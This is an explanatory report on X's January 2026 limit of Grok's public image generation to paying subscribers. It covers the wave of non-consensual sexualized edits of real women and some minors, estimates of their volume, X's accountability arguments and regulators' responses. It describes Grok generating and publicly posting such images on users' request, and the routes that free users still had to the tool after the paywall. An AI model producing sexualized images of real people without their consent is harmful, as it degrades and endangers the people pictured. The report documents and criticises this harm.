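# X's January 2026 restriction of Grok image generation to paying subscribers

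## How Grok's image tools on X worked and what changed on 9 January 2026

Grok is an AI chatbot that answers questions and makes pictures on request. Elon Musk founded its developer, xAI, in March 2023, a few months after buying Twitter, which he renamed X. xAI released Grok in November 2023 and took over X in March 2025, so in January 2026 the company that built the chatbot also owned the social network where it posted its pictures. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI and X in February 2026.

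In the last days of 2025, X users began asking Grok in very large numbers to undress or sexualize photographs of real people, mostly women, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 9 January 2026, as governments in Europe and Asia demanded action, X limited Grok's image generation and editing in public replies to paying subscribers. X called the limit an extra layer of protection, and critics replied that charging for the tool did not make it safe. Much of the dispute is about the limit's scope, since it applied to only one of several ways users could reach Grok's image tools.

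### From a posted photo to a public reply

xAI runs an X account for Grok, @grok. Any user can mention the account in a post, and it replies in the same thread. xAI described the account as in many ways like any other on X, according to *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada under the country's private-sector privacy law.

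In a typical case, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat, just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw notifications that other users were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She told Reuters that she had assumed the chatbot would not do it (*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*, 2026).

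A user who wanted to change the clothing of someone in a photo only had to reply to it, tag @grok and type a short instruction in everyday language. Grok's image model then made a new version of the photo with the clothing changed and the face still recognizable. The @grok account posted that version as a reply under the original, where anyone could see it. The City of Baltimore says in *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), a consumer-protection suit still at the stage of allegations, that Grok takes three to five seconds to generate up to four images from a text prompt.

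At no point did anyone ask the person in the picture. Both companies told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had no process for obtaining that person's consent, and that responsibility for the content lay mainly with the user who typed the request. The user was usually a stranger to the post, too. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 per cent of them were replies, and in 97.5 per cent of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. (The figure covers every kind of request, including plain questions; at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image.)

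Because the exchange was public, one altered image tended to lead to another. When Yukari protested on X, copycats asked Grok for more explicit versions. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes a 23-year-old student it identifies only as Maddie. She found that one stranger had used Grok to cut her boyfriend out of a photo and put her in a bikini, and that a second had then asked for something more revealing. She and her friends reported the images to X and heard nothing back.

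### How access widened

Grok gained its image tools in stages, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The chatbot inside X began generating images in August 2024 using another company's model, which xAI replaced with its own in December. The @grok account began making images from text in March 2025 and editing existing images about a month later. Cases of users having Grok replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie surfaced as early as May 2025. In July, xAI moved all its services to a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving real people's faces when editing images.

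Grok's image features on X were initially free, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The City of Baltimore alleges that xAI made Grok Imagine free for all users around 7 August 2025, and that it appears to have produced more non-consensual intimate images (nude or sexual pictures of real people, made or shared without their agreement) from then on.

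On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI added an "Edit image" button to pictures across X, whoever had posted them. The button appeared when a user moved the mouse over a picture; the user typed the desired change into a box and Grok returned the altered picture. Musk promoted it on Christmas Day with a video in which someone adds two children to a photo of a couple. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that the button was on by default, that nobody could opt out, and that people received no notice when a stranger edited their picture. X's mobile app already had the same feature, though few people would have come across it. It was in a menu that opened when a user pressed and held an image, and had been there since at least April, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025), a post on a personal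 technology blog.

Clicking the button sent the user to standalone Grok, the website and app that xAI runs outside X. The finished image went only to that user, instead of appearing in a public reply, and the user could download it or post it on X.

The surge in images posted by the @grok account looks more like the effect of publicity than of a new capability. The account had been able to edit photos since the spring. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, found that it posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, and the button was live for most of those days. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and over the nine days from then the account posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many. The button may well have shown people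 what Grok could do with somebody else's picture, and Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, places the start of the complaints after its release.

### How many images

Journalists and researchers tried to measure the abuse while it was going on. Their figures range from a few dozen images to three million, mostly because they counted different things.

The smallest count, by Reuters, covers requests. On Friday 2 January, Reuters reviewed what users publicly asked of Grok during ten minutes around midday, US Eastern time, and found 102 attempts to have it edit people into bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. This count is useful because it includes the failures, and shows that about a quarter of the attempts produced something. It does not measure total volume, because most of the requests disappeared from X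 within 90 minutes, and Reuters said that it could not determine the full scale. The Guardian reported a larger sample of requests from a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who found that nearly three-quarters of roughly 500 collected posts sought non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added.

Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes (realistic fabricated images of real people), instead counted the images that the @grok account posted over 24 hours from 5 to 6 January. Oh classed about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying", or 85 per cent of everything the account produced. The five other leading sites for such material averaged 79 new undressing images an hour, by Oh's count, though it is unclear from The Star whether that means 79 each or 79 in total. Grok's figure is at least about 17 times larger, but the comparison somewhat overstates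 the gap because "sexually suggestive" is a looser category than "undressing".

Conger and colleagues produced one of the two estimates that cover the whole surge. According to an analytics company that collects posts on X, @grok posted 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of them, from the first week of January, through two AI models, one to pick out images containing women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by eye. The newspaper estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, most likely sexualized women, and called this figure conservative.

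The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images between 29 December and 8 January. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65 per cent, counted as sexualized, which scales up to 3,002,712. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the rate as about 190 a minute over the 11 days.

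Differing definitions explain far more of the gap between 1.8 million and three million than the two extra days, which add only some 200,000 images. The newspaper counted sexualized images of women, while the Center also counted those of men and children. The Center treated an image as sexual if the person was in a sexual position, wore revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or had fluid on them that was meant to look sexual, so a plain beach photograph could qualify. The estimates also don't directly measure consent, since a picture that a user had made of herself would count the same as one that a stranger had made of her. The number of non-consensual images, though surely very large, must therefore be somewhat lower than three million.

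If Oh's 6,700 images an hour made up 85 per cent of the output, the account was posting just under 8,000 an hour in all, but 4.4 million over nine days averages around 20,000 an hour. The more likely explanation is that Oh's collection missed some posts, which would make 6,700 an hour an undercount. The surge was uneven, but that is less likely to explain the gap because 5 January was near its middle.

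The figure for children needs more care than the others. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone gives a plausible range of very roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before counting any errors in judging age from a generated picture. Bouchaud reported that 2 per cent of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That share includes children in any clothing, as well as 18-year-olds, so it is not a count of sexualized minors. A manual check of that group found 30 images of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire, including some of small children. That is less than a third of the Center's rate, but the period was mostly before the peak and the definition was narrower. Neither figure is a legal finding of child sexual abuse material (sexual imagery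 of people under 18), which countries define differently.

All of these counts cover only what users could see on X. Images that people made through standalone Grok stayed private unless the user shared them, and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had no reliable way to tell how many of those were harmful.

### What changed on 9 January

X made the change overnight between Thursday 8 and Friday 9 January, according to CNN (2026), while Conger and colleagues date it to the 8th. Figueiredo (2026) reported it in *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users* by 09:58 GMT on the 9th, which was 1:58 a.m. in California, so both dates may be right.

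From 9 January 2026, non-subscribers who tagged @grok and asked for a picture got a text reply: "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers." The reply also included a link to subscribe "to unlock these features". A Reuters reporter who asked for a picture of himself in a bikini that day received this message instead of an image.

The 9 January change was a paywall, which limited who could use the feature but not what it could make. The reporter's request failed because he had not paid, and he would have received the same message if he had asked for any other image. Users who paid $8 a month could still tag @grok under other people's photographs, and 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* noted that the resulting images still appeared in everyone's feed, including those of non-subscribers. The following week, X announced a content block for public replies, which would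 limit what Grok could make there for all users.

Free users kept every other way of making an image. The table includes a fourth route not described above, the Grok tab, where users talk to the chatbot on X outside any public thread.

| Route | Where the image appeared | Free users on 9 January |
|---|---|---|
| Public Grok reply (tagging @grok on X) | In the thread, visible to anyone | Closed |
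| "Edit image" button on X | To the user, who could download or post it | Open |
| Grok tab inside X | To the user, who could share or post it | Open |
| Standalone Grok (website and app) | To the user, who could share or download it | Open |

CNN reported that same day that the button, the website and the app all still worked without payment. *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Limits Some Image Generation on X*, an updated Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, found that X users could still make sexualized images in the tab and then post them to X themselves. Free users had lost the automatic step, in which Grok published the picture under the victim's own post, so posting took them a little longer.

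Many of the first reports missed this. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, wrote that xAI had restricted Grok's image generation "to paying subscribers only" and that the vast majority of users could no longer access it. An earlier version of the Reuters story, published by Arab News as *Musk's AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026), had a similarly sweeping headline, though its text mentioned that the standalone app remained free. The updated version's headline used the phrase "limits some image generation".

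The mistake is understandable because reporters had little to go on except Grok's automated message, which refers to image generation and editing in general and does not mention that the limit applied only to public replies. X did not immediately answer Reuters or CNN, a representative told Nolan that X was "looking into" the restrictions, and xAI's press address sent its usual automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Anyone who wanted to know how far the limit reached had to try the other routes.

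## X's case for limiting the tool to paying subscribers

X took five days to give a reason for the limit. On 9 January the only explanation was a statement generated by Grok that the restriction followed "backlash over misuse", according to Mashable's *Grok says it has restricted image generation to subscribers after deepfake concerns* (2026). That is plausible, but nobody at X had said it. Belanger (2026), in *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing*, objected that people were once again treating the chatbot as a company spokesperson. When Mashable asked X, it pointed to a post on its Safety account from several days earlier.

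That post sets out how X saw the problem, but it can't explain the limit because X published it on Saturday 3 January, before the limit existed. X said that it removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with law enforcement, and that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that X didn't apologize for how Grok worked.

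Musk made the comparison to uploading in reply to an X user called DogeDesigner, who had compared Grok to a pen, whose holder decides what to write. X's Safety account then quoted Musk's reply, as Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) recounts.

### The statement of 14 January

X finally explained itself on the evening of Wednesday 14 January, in a post that Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* called "pretty confusing". The confusion is understandable, because X announced one new worldwide rule, repeated an existing one and added another for certain countries.

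X said the worldwide rule stopped the @grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. StateScoop's *Baltimore sues X, claiming Grok lacks ‘meaningful guardrails’ for explicit deepfakes* (2026) quotes X as saying the block applied to "all users, including paid subscribers".

X then repeated that only paying subscribers could create or edit images through the Grok account. It said the limit added "an extra layer of protection" by helping to ensure that people who abused the account "to violate the law or our policies can be held accountable".

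X said it would use a geoblock, a restriction based on the user's country, to stop all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing where such images are illegal. The block would apply both to @grok and to the Grok tab. X also restated its "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content, and promised to remove the most serious material, according to The Nightly's *X blocks Grok from editing real people into bikinis after abuse allegations*.

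In this statement the paywall supplements a content block, but for five days the paywall was the only new measure that anyone outside the company knew about. xAI later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had introduced both measures for @grok on 8 January and had extended the block to the Grok tab and standalone Grok on the 14th. However, the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) quotes a March letter from the companies' lawyers to Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse and had sued them. The lawyers wrote that strict limits on images of real people in revealing clothing had applied worldwide since "at least 20 January".

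Both dates could be right, since xAI may have started with a partial block and kept tightening it. But if a working block existed on 8 January, X kept quiet about its better safeguard for most of a week while governments criticized the weaker one.

### Payment as identification

In its statement, X defended the paywall only on the grounds of accountability. Anyone can open an X account under an invented name and, if they lose it, open another for free. Subscribers also give X their payment details, so they have more reason to expect consequences for misusing the tool, and if they misuse it anyway, X has information it can give the police. They would also have to pay for another subscription to replace a suspended account.

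Reporters had inferred much of this reasoning before X stated it. Figueiredo pointed out on 9 January that the limit restricted the feature to people who provide full account and payment details. TechSpot (2026) presumed that subscribers would behave because X could identify them, and DW later described the purpose as preventing abuse by anonymous users. In the Amsterdam case, the companies argued that nobody could generate images anonymously through the @grok account because it now made images only for subscribers.

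xAI had reasoned in a similar way before the scandal. In a privacy impact assessment of Grok, a document in which a company sets out a product's risks to personal information, it noted that it limited how many requests people could make without logging in. This would discourage bad actors, it wrote, and make it likelier that any abuse came from "a verifiable Grok User account" that xAI could shut off. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI also rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk, and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them at once. The people who tagged @grok in early January were already logged in to X accounts that the company could suspend, and they did it anyway, in public.

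Knowing who a user is doesn't stop Grok from making an abusive image and posting it within seconds. Billing details become useful only if somebody notices the abuse and X acts on it. Fernández (2026), in *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*, a letter from X to British MPs, described a combination of automated detection, human review and user reports. He gave suspension figures for impersonation and for people running multiple accounts, but none for abuse of Grok. X told the Canadian regulator that, by 6 March, it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. That is very few for a country with about 8.8 million daily X users, though the figure covers only posts reported there and so isn't directly comparable with worldwide estimates in the millions.

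xAI has published larger numbers. About six months after the scandal it sued a user, Terry Harwood, over child sexual abuse material that it alleges he made with Grok. In its complaint it said that it had suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to nearly 250 arrests in 2026. If these figures are right, enforcement is real, and a would-be abuser has something to fear. But the Center deals with crimes against children, so the reports and arrests say little about the risk to someone who undresses a photo of an adult, which was the more common abuse in January.

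In the same case, xAI alleges that Harwood opened several xAI accounts under false identities, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). The accounts were not necessarily paid, and a card payment would have made the deception harder. The false names also did not protect him for good, since the authorities had arrested him before xAI sued. Even so, determined abusers are the most likely to hide their identities, and the paywall would probably deter them less than casual users.

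The argument also applied at least as strongly to the ways of making images that X left open to free users. If anonymity was the danger, it made little sense to charge for images in public replies but not for images made privately in standalone Grok. xAI seems to have come to agree. By June it had told the Canadian regulator that free users could no longer make images or videos in standalone Grok's Imagine tab, and that it had capped what they could make in the chat tab.

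### Fewer users, fewer images

A drop in the number of images is probably the most obvious effect of charging for something that used to be free, though X did not make this argument in its statement. Most users do not pay, and some who had joined in for a joke would not spend $8 to continue.

KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) gives a history that would support X's case. It reports that tagging @grok for an edit began as a feature for premium subscribers, that image generation opened to all X users in December 2025, and that the flood of sexualized images came around that time. But the dates are doubtful, because the City of Baltimore says Grok's newer image model became free to use in August. The increase therefore can't be attributed to free access alone.

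How much a paywall cuts volume depends on what share of the images came from people who were already paying. Oh's figure of 6,700 sexualized images an hour in early January can illustrate this, though the result is not an estimate. If every free user stopped and every subscriber carried on as before, the number left would be 6,700 multiplied by that share.

| Assumed share of images from paying subscribers | Sexualized images an hour after the limit |
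|---|---|
| 5% | 335 |
| 25% | 1,675 |
| 50% | 3,350 |
| 75% | 5,025 |

If paying subscribers made 25 per cent of the images, the limit would remove the other three-quarters and still leave about 40,000 a day, or 1,675 an hour. If one in twenty of the removed images came back because free users subscribed, the hourly number would rise to about 1,930. The table covers only public replies, so it omits people who moved to the "Edit image" button or standalone Grok.

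It is hard to say which row is closest to the truth. Nolan reported that most users had lost access, which suggests that subscribers' share was low, but people who pay for X probably use it more than people who don't, and may well have made a disproportionate number of the images. A news report carried by LexisNexis (2026) noted that subscriber numbers for Grok are not public and described a noticeable decline in explicit deepfakes on 9 January. Subscriber numbers would not settle the matter anyway, because the answer depends on subscribers' share of requests, which X could work out from its own records.

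X told the Canadian regulator in March that its January measures had together cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it did not specify the baseline. If that figure is accurate, the paywall alone can't have reduced violations by much more than half, since the measures also included the content block and tighter xAI filters.

### Fewer images in public view

A third argument is that the limit took pictures out of public threads, where they advertised the tool to anyone scrolling past. X did not make this argument either. It comes from TechSpot, which suggested that X wanted a quick way to get controversial edits out of the feed.

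This argument is arguably the best of the three, because it does not depend on X catching anyone. Imitation helped drive the surge, as when copycats responded to Yukari's protest and when the number of images jumped after Musk's bikini picture. A public reply also does particular harm because it appears under the victim's own post, where people who know her can see it. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that many women celebrated the change, and that some who had seen a rise in attempts to undress them called it a step forward for women's dignity and safety. If even a modest share of free users did not bother to make an image elsewhere and post it by hand, those women were right that something had improved.

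X's case has two problems. Subscribers' images remained as public as before, so the limit reduced the number of public examples but didn't eliminate them. Images that move out of public threads are also harder to find, so a woman pictured in one may never learn that it exists, and researchers can't count it.

xAI had also taken a different view of publicity before the crisis. It told the Canadian regulator that @grok had not needed a privacy assessment of its own, because the account merely gave people another way to reach existing services. The regulator disagreed, on the ground that @grok shares its images with everyone who can see the thread. The visibility argument works only if the regulator is right about that.

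### Who is responsible for the image

X's case rests on the idea, from Musk's reply in early January, that the person who asks for an illegal image should be held responsible for it. The companies have since repeated this to the Canadian regulator, adding that people use the tools for "personal" and "artistic" purposes. At the Amsterdam hearing, xAI said that it could not stop all abuse and that the court should not penalize it for the acts of malicious users. Its lawyers cited the subscriber limit among the safeguards it had added, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026).

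On this view, the companies already had several rules about content and did not need a new one. xAI's Acceptable Use Policy prohibits the sexualization of children and "[d]epicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner". The X Rules, as Fernández described them in April, ban non-consensual nudity, unwanted sexual content and unwanted sexual objectification, whether a person or an AI made the material. The limit added a condition of access without changing these rules, so a request that broke them on 7 January still broke them on 10 January, whether or not the user had a subscription.

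However, much of the abuse fell near the edge of those rules. Putting a stranger's face on a body in a bikini is humiliating, but a user could easily believe that the image was neither pornographic nor nude, and in many countries it was not clearly illegal. Identifying users does not deter them from doing something they think is allowed. Musk is unlikely to have discouraged them when he wrote on 2 January that he couldn't stop laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. The content block of 14 January addressed this gap by naming bikinis, which the paywall could not do.

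Musk's other replies suggest that he wanted the law, not public disapproval, to set the boundary. After the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that all options were on the table, including a ban on X, Musk wrote on 10 January that the government wanted "any excuse for censorship". On 14 January he wrote that Grok's adult setting should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, much as R-rated films do, but not of real people, and that the standard would vary with each country's laws. He also said that he knew of no "naked underage images" made by Grok: "Literally zero." This denial covered only naked images. On 28 December the @grok account had posted an apology for an image of two girls, whose ages it estimated at between 12 and 16, in sexualized clothing.

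The company may bear responsibility for illegal images, although Musk's position on free expression is coherent and most people would agree that someone who sets out to make such an image deserves punishment. Someone who uploads a picture already has it, whereas Grok makes a new one. The comparison with a pen is even weaker for public replies, because a pen does not publish what its owner writes. xAI runs the @grok account, which posted the offending replies regardless of who requested them, and Fernández told MPs that the X Rules apply to whatever that account shares.

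## The case that a paywall was not an adequate safeguard

The British government and the European Commission both rejected the paywall on the day it took effect. By 26 January, regulators in Asia, 35 US attorneys general and a coalition of campaign groups had also objected. Some of these objections are stronger than others, and X had a partial answer to most of them.

### A limit on who may ask

At a briefing in Brussels on 9 January, the Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said of the limit, "This doesn't change our fundamental issue, paid subscription or non-paid subscription." He said the Commission did not want to see such images at all and was asking platforms to ensure that their design and systems did not allow them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk’s Grok under fire over sexualised images despite new limits* (2026). Stieffatre reports in *X’s restricting Grok AI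 to paying users “doesn’t change” fundamental issue* that the Commission also asked how making illegal content with Grok was "even possible in the EU".

Regnier argued that a paywall does not change the tool itself. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that the restriction put no "meaningful limitations" on the model. He called the logic behind the restriction reactive and doubted that payment details would identify many offenders, since people can give false ones.

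After the restriction, many people could still ask Grok to undress strangers in images. UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations Call* (2026), an open letter to Apple from the American women's group and its allies, puts the number of paying X subscribers at no fewer than one million. Most of them presumably had no interest in undressing strangers. But if one subscriber in six had made a single such image a day, they would have matched the 6,700 an hour that Genevieve Oh counted in early January.

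Some of the abusers were apparently already paying subscribers. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Nolan that users had turned photos from her X profile into explicit images, some of which showed her as a minor. She said many of the accounts targeting her were verified, a status that X sells with its subscriptions. "It's not effective at all," she said of the restriction. She is one person, and her link to Musk may have drawn unusual attackers. But X's argument depends on subscribers behaving better because the company knows who they are, and her experience is evidence against this. St. Clair also said that X removed her paid status after she spoke out, without telling her or refunding the fee.

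Emma Pickering, who leads work on technology-facilitated abuse at the domestic abuse charity Refuge, gave X more credit than most critics did. She accepted that the limit might "marginally reduce volume and improve traceability", but said traceability was little comfort while so few cases of intimate image abuse end in a conviction. St. Clair objected that the limit left victims to report the abuse and the police to spend resources tracking down the perpetrators.

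British law also had a gap. Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already an offence, but a law against creating one was not yet in force. On 12 January the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised MPs that it would be that week. When Grok posted an image in a public reply, the user had asked for it but the @grok account shared it, so it was not obvious whom the existing offence covered.

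X's best answer was the content block it announced on 14 January. In Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*, Jonathan Lewis, X's UK managing director, called the block the "first principle" and the paywall an addition to it. Subscribers could still change the colour of someone's hair or clothes.

If the block worked, it would largely meet the objection, because nobody could make abusive edits and payment would only decide who could make harmless ones. But critics on 9 January knew only about the paywall. After X announced the block, Regnier said on 14 January that the Commission would check whether the changes protected people and would use its full powers if they did not, according to Reuters' *EU will carefully assess X’s promised changes to Grok, spokesperson says* (2026).

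### Abuse as a paid service

The British prime minister's office said on 9 January that X had simply turned a feature that could create unlawful images "into a premium service". It said this was "insulting the victims of misogyny and sexual violence". Its spokesperson said that another media company with unlawful images on billboards in town centres would take them down immediately or face a public backlash. Three days later, Keir Starmer warned that companies which "profit from harm and abuse" lose the right to regulate themselves, as reported in The Star's *UK regulator opens probe into X over sexualised AI imagery* (2026).

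Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for AI and digital affairs, called the change "completely hypocritical" and a "scam". She said people would pay to use the function and X would get the income. France 24 first published her remarks, which also appear in Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026). Refuge called the limit "the monetisation of abuse", and St. Clair called it "a money grab".

The claim that X introduced the paywall to make money is not very convincing. At $8 each, 100,000 new subscribers would bring in $800,000 a month, which is small compared with the fine X risked in the UK alone, where the maximum is at least £18 million. X was under pressure from several governments at once, and it could switch on a paywall overnight.

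The objection is stronger as a point about incentives, because once a company sells access to an image tool, every new restriction on its output gives some customers less reason to pay. The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that xAI had already used Grok's "spicy mode", which generates explicit content, as a marketing point (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026)). On 9 January, Grok's refusal message included a link to subscribe, so X was advertising the paid tool to people whose requests for abusive images had just failed.

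Even if X mainly wanted users' payment details, it could have asked free users to register a card without charging them. It could also have switched off image-making in replies until it was ready to announce a content block. X's statement of 14 January did not explain why it preferred a fee to either alternative. Jenna Sherman, UltraViolet's campaign director, complained that Musk had made image abuse "a paid feature" instead of taking Grok down until it had proper safeguards (UltraViolet's *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations* (2026)).

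X's reasoning also does not address the complaint that the change was insulting, which would stand even if X had lost money on it. Azaleea Carlea, legal director of the Women's Legal Defense and Education Fund, said that survivors have to live with the trauma while technology companies profit from the tools that cause it. A woman who had spent a week reporting pictures of herself could reasonably resent learning that the tool used to make them was now a subscriber benefit.

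### The routes left open

The limit left free users three other ways to make images. X never really disputed this, and campaigners used it to widen their demands beyond X.

On 14 January, UltraViolet and 27 other groups, including the Consumer Federation of America, the National Organization for Women and the children's group Fairplay, published letters asking Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. They called the campaign "Get Grok Gone". In their letter to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, the groups noted that the image features were still available in the Grok app. They cited Apple's rules, which require apps to obey the law wherever they are available and exclude services that people mainly use for bullying or the "objectification of real people". They argued that Apple was both enabling the abuse and profiting from it.

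Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, had already written to Apple and Google. Both companies have told the public and the courts that their app stores are safer than letting people download apps directly. The senators wrote that inaction would undermine those claims and "make a mockery of your moderation practices" (Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Neither company had publicly responded to the groups' letters when Quartz covered the campaign.

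Removing the apps from the stores would have been an incomplete remedy too. It would have stopped new downloads and put heavy commercial pressure on X, but X and Grok both work in a web browser. It would also have removed a whole social network from the stores because of one feature. The senators' proposal was easier to defend because they wanted the apps removed only until Musk had dealt with the problem.

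X has a reasonable defence for starting with public replies, and one of its critics supplied part of it. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America had led a complaint about Grok's image tool in August 2025. Four days before the limit, Winters (2026) recalled in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* that the tool had then been part of a standalone app that made using real photos harder. By January, he was alarmed that the @grok account would make such images on command in a public feed. If public replies were the most dangerous route, it made sense to restrict them first.

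It made less sense to stop at the paywall, or to leave users to discover the other routes to image generation. An extra step is unlikely to stop an ex-partner or a persistent harasser. X's 14 January announcement did not fully close the gap. According to Campaign Asia, the worldwide rule covered @grok but not the standalone app, where X promised a block only in countries that ban such images. A woman's protection on the app would therefore depend on the law in the country of the person editing her photo.

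### The duty on the service

X held that the person who asks for an illegal image is responsible for it. British and EU law can punish that person too, but the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act also require the company that runs the service to look for risks and reduce them before anyone is hurt.

| | Online Safety Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Ofcom | European Commission |
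| Main duties | Assess the risk of people in the UK seeing illegal content, take appropriate steps to prevent it, and remove it swiftly once aware of it | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm linked to gender-based violence |
| Before a major change | Update the risk assessment | Assess the new risks and report to the Commission |
| Maximum fine | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
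| Investigation of X over Grok opened | 12 January 2026 | 26 January 2026 |

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday the 9th to explain how it was protecting British users. X met the deadline, which fell on the day the paywall took effect, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation the following Monday. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine, among other things, whether X had considered users' privacy, assessed the risks to children and used effective age checks to keep them from pornography. It called the measures of 14 January "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open.

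Before reaching a decision, Ofcom must gather evidence, issue any provisional finding and let the company respond. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or to order advertisers and payment providers to withdraw from it. An order against payment providers would also cut off the subscriptions X's safeguard relied on.

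The European Commission moved more slowly. On 8 January it ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Commission President criticises X over spread of deepfakes*), and on 26 January it opened a formal case. It said the risks "seem to have materialised" (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the investigation would determine whether X had treated Europeans' rights "as collateral damage of its service" (EU Reporter, 2026).

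Neither law forbids a paywall, and X could count one among the steps it took to reduce risk. X could also fairly say that Regnier overstated its obligations. He spoke of systems that do not allow illegal images at all, whereas the Digital Services Act requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risk. Some abuse will get past the safeguards of almost any image generator, so a few abusive images would not prove a breach. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* also notes that opening a case does not prejudge the result.

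The paywall was still a poor fit for these duties. It came after the harm and could not make up for the risk assessment that X should have done before it launched the features. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reports that X had made no such assessment before it built Grok into the platform, one of the points the Commission set out to establish. The British duties also concern what people see, and anyone scrolling through X, including a child, could still see the images that subscribers made.

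The law also had gaps. In January the Commission could not regulate Grok directly as an AI system, heise online explains, because the EU's AI Act was not yet fully in force. It therefore had to act through X, and its case concerned Grok's functions inside the social network. Ofcom was also investigating X but was still deciding whether to investigate xAI's provision of Grok. So the regulators' position was weakest on standalone Grok, which the paywall also did not cover.

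Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January, after initial findings that it lacked effective safeguards against pornographic images based on real photos of residents. Malaysia followed on Sunday and said its block would last until effective safeguards were in place (Michigan Public's *Malaysia, Indonesia become first to block Musk's Grok over AI deepfakes* (2026)).

Malaysia's regulator sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January. The regulator said X's replies, on 7 and 9 January, dealt mainly with how users could report images and ignored the risks in the tool's design and operation (Bernama). Relying on reports leaves victims to act after an image has been made. The paywall blocked non-subscribers before Grok made an image, but it also left the tool's design unchanged.

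The two blocks are weaker evidence against the paywall than they may seem. Both countries already had strict rules on online pornography (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*), and they might have acted even if everyone in the pictures had consented. Malaysia also lifted its block on 23 January, two days after a meeting with X, once the company confirmed it had put the required measures in place (Bernama). The authorities relied largely on X's confirmation when they restored access, though they promised to keep monitoring.

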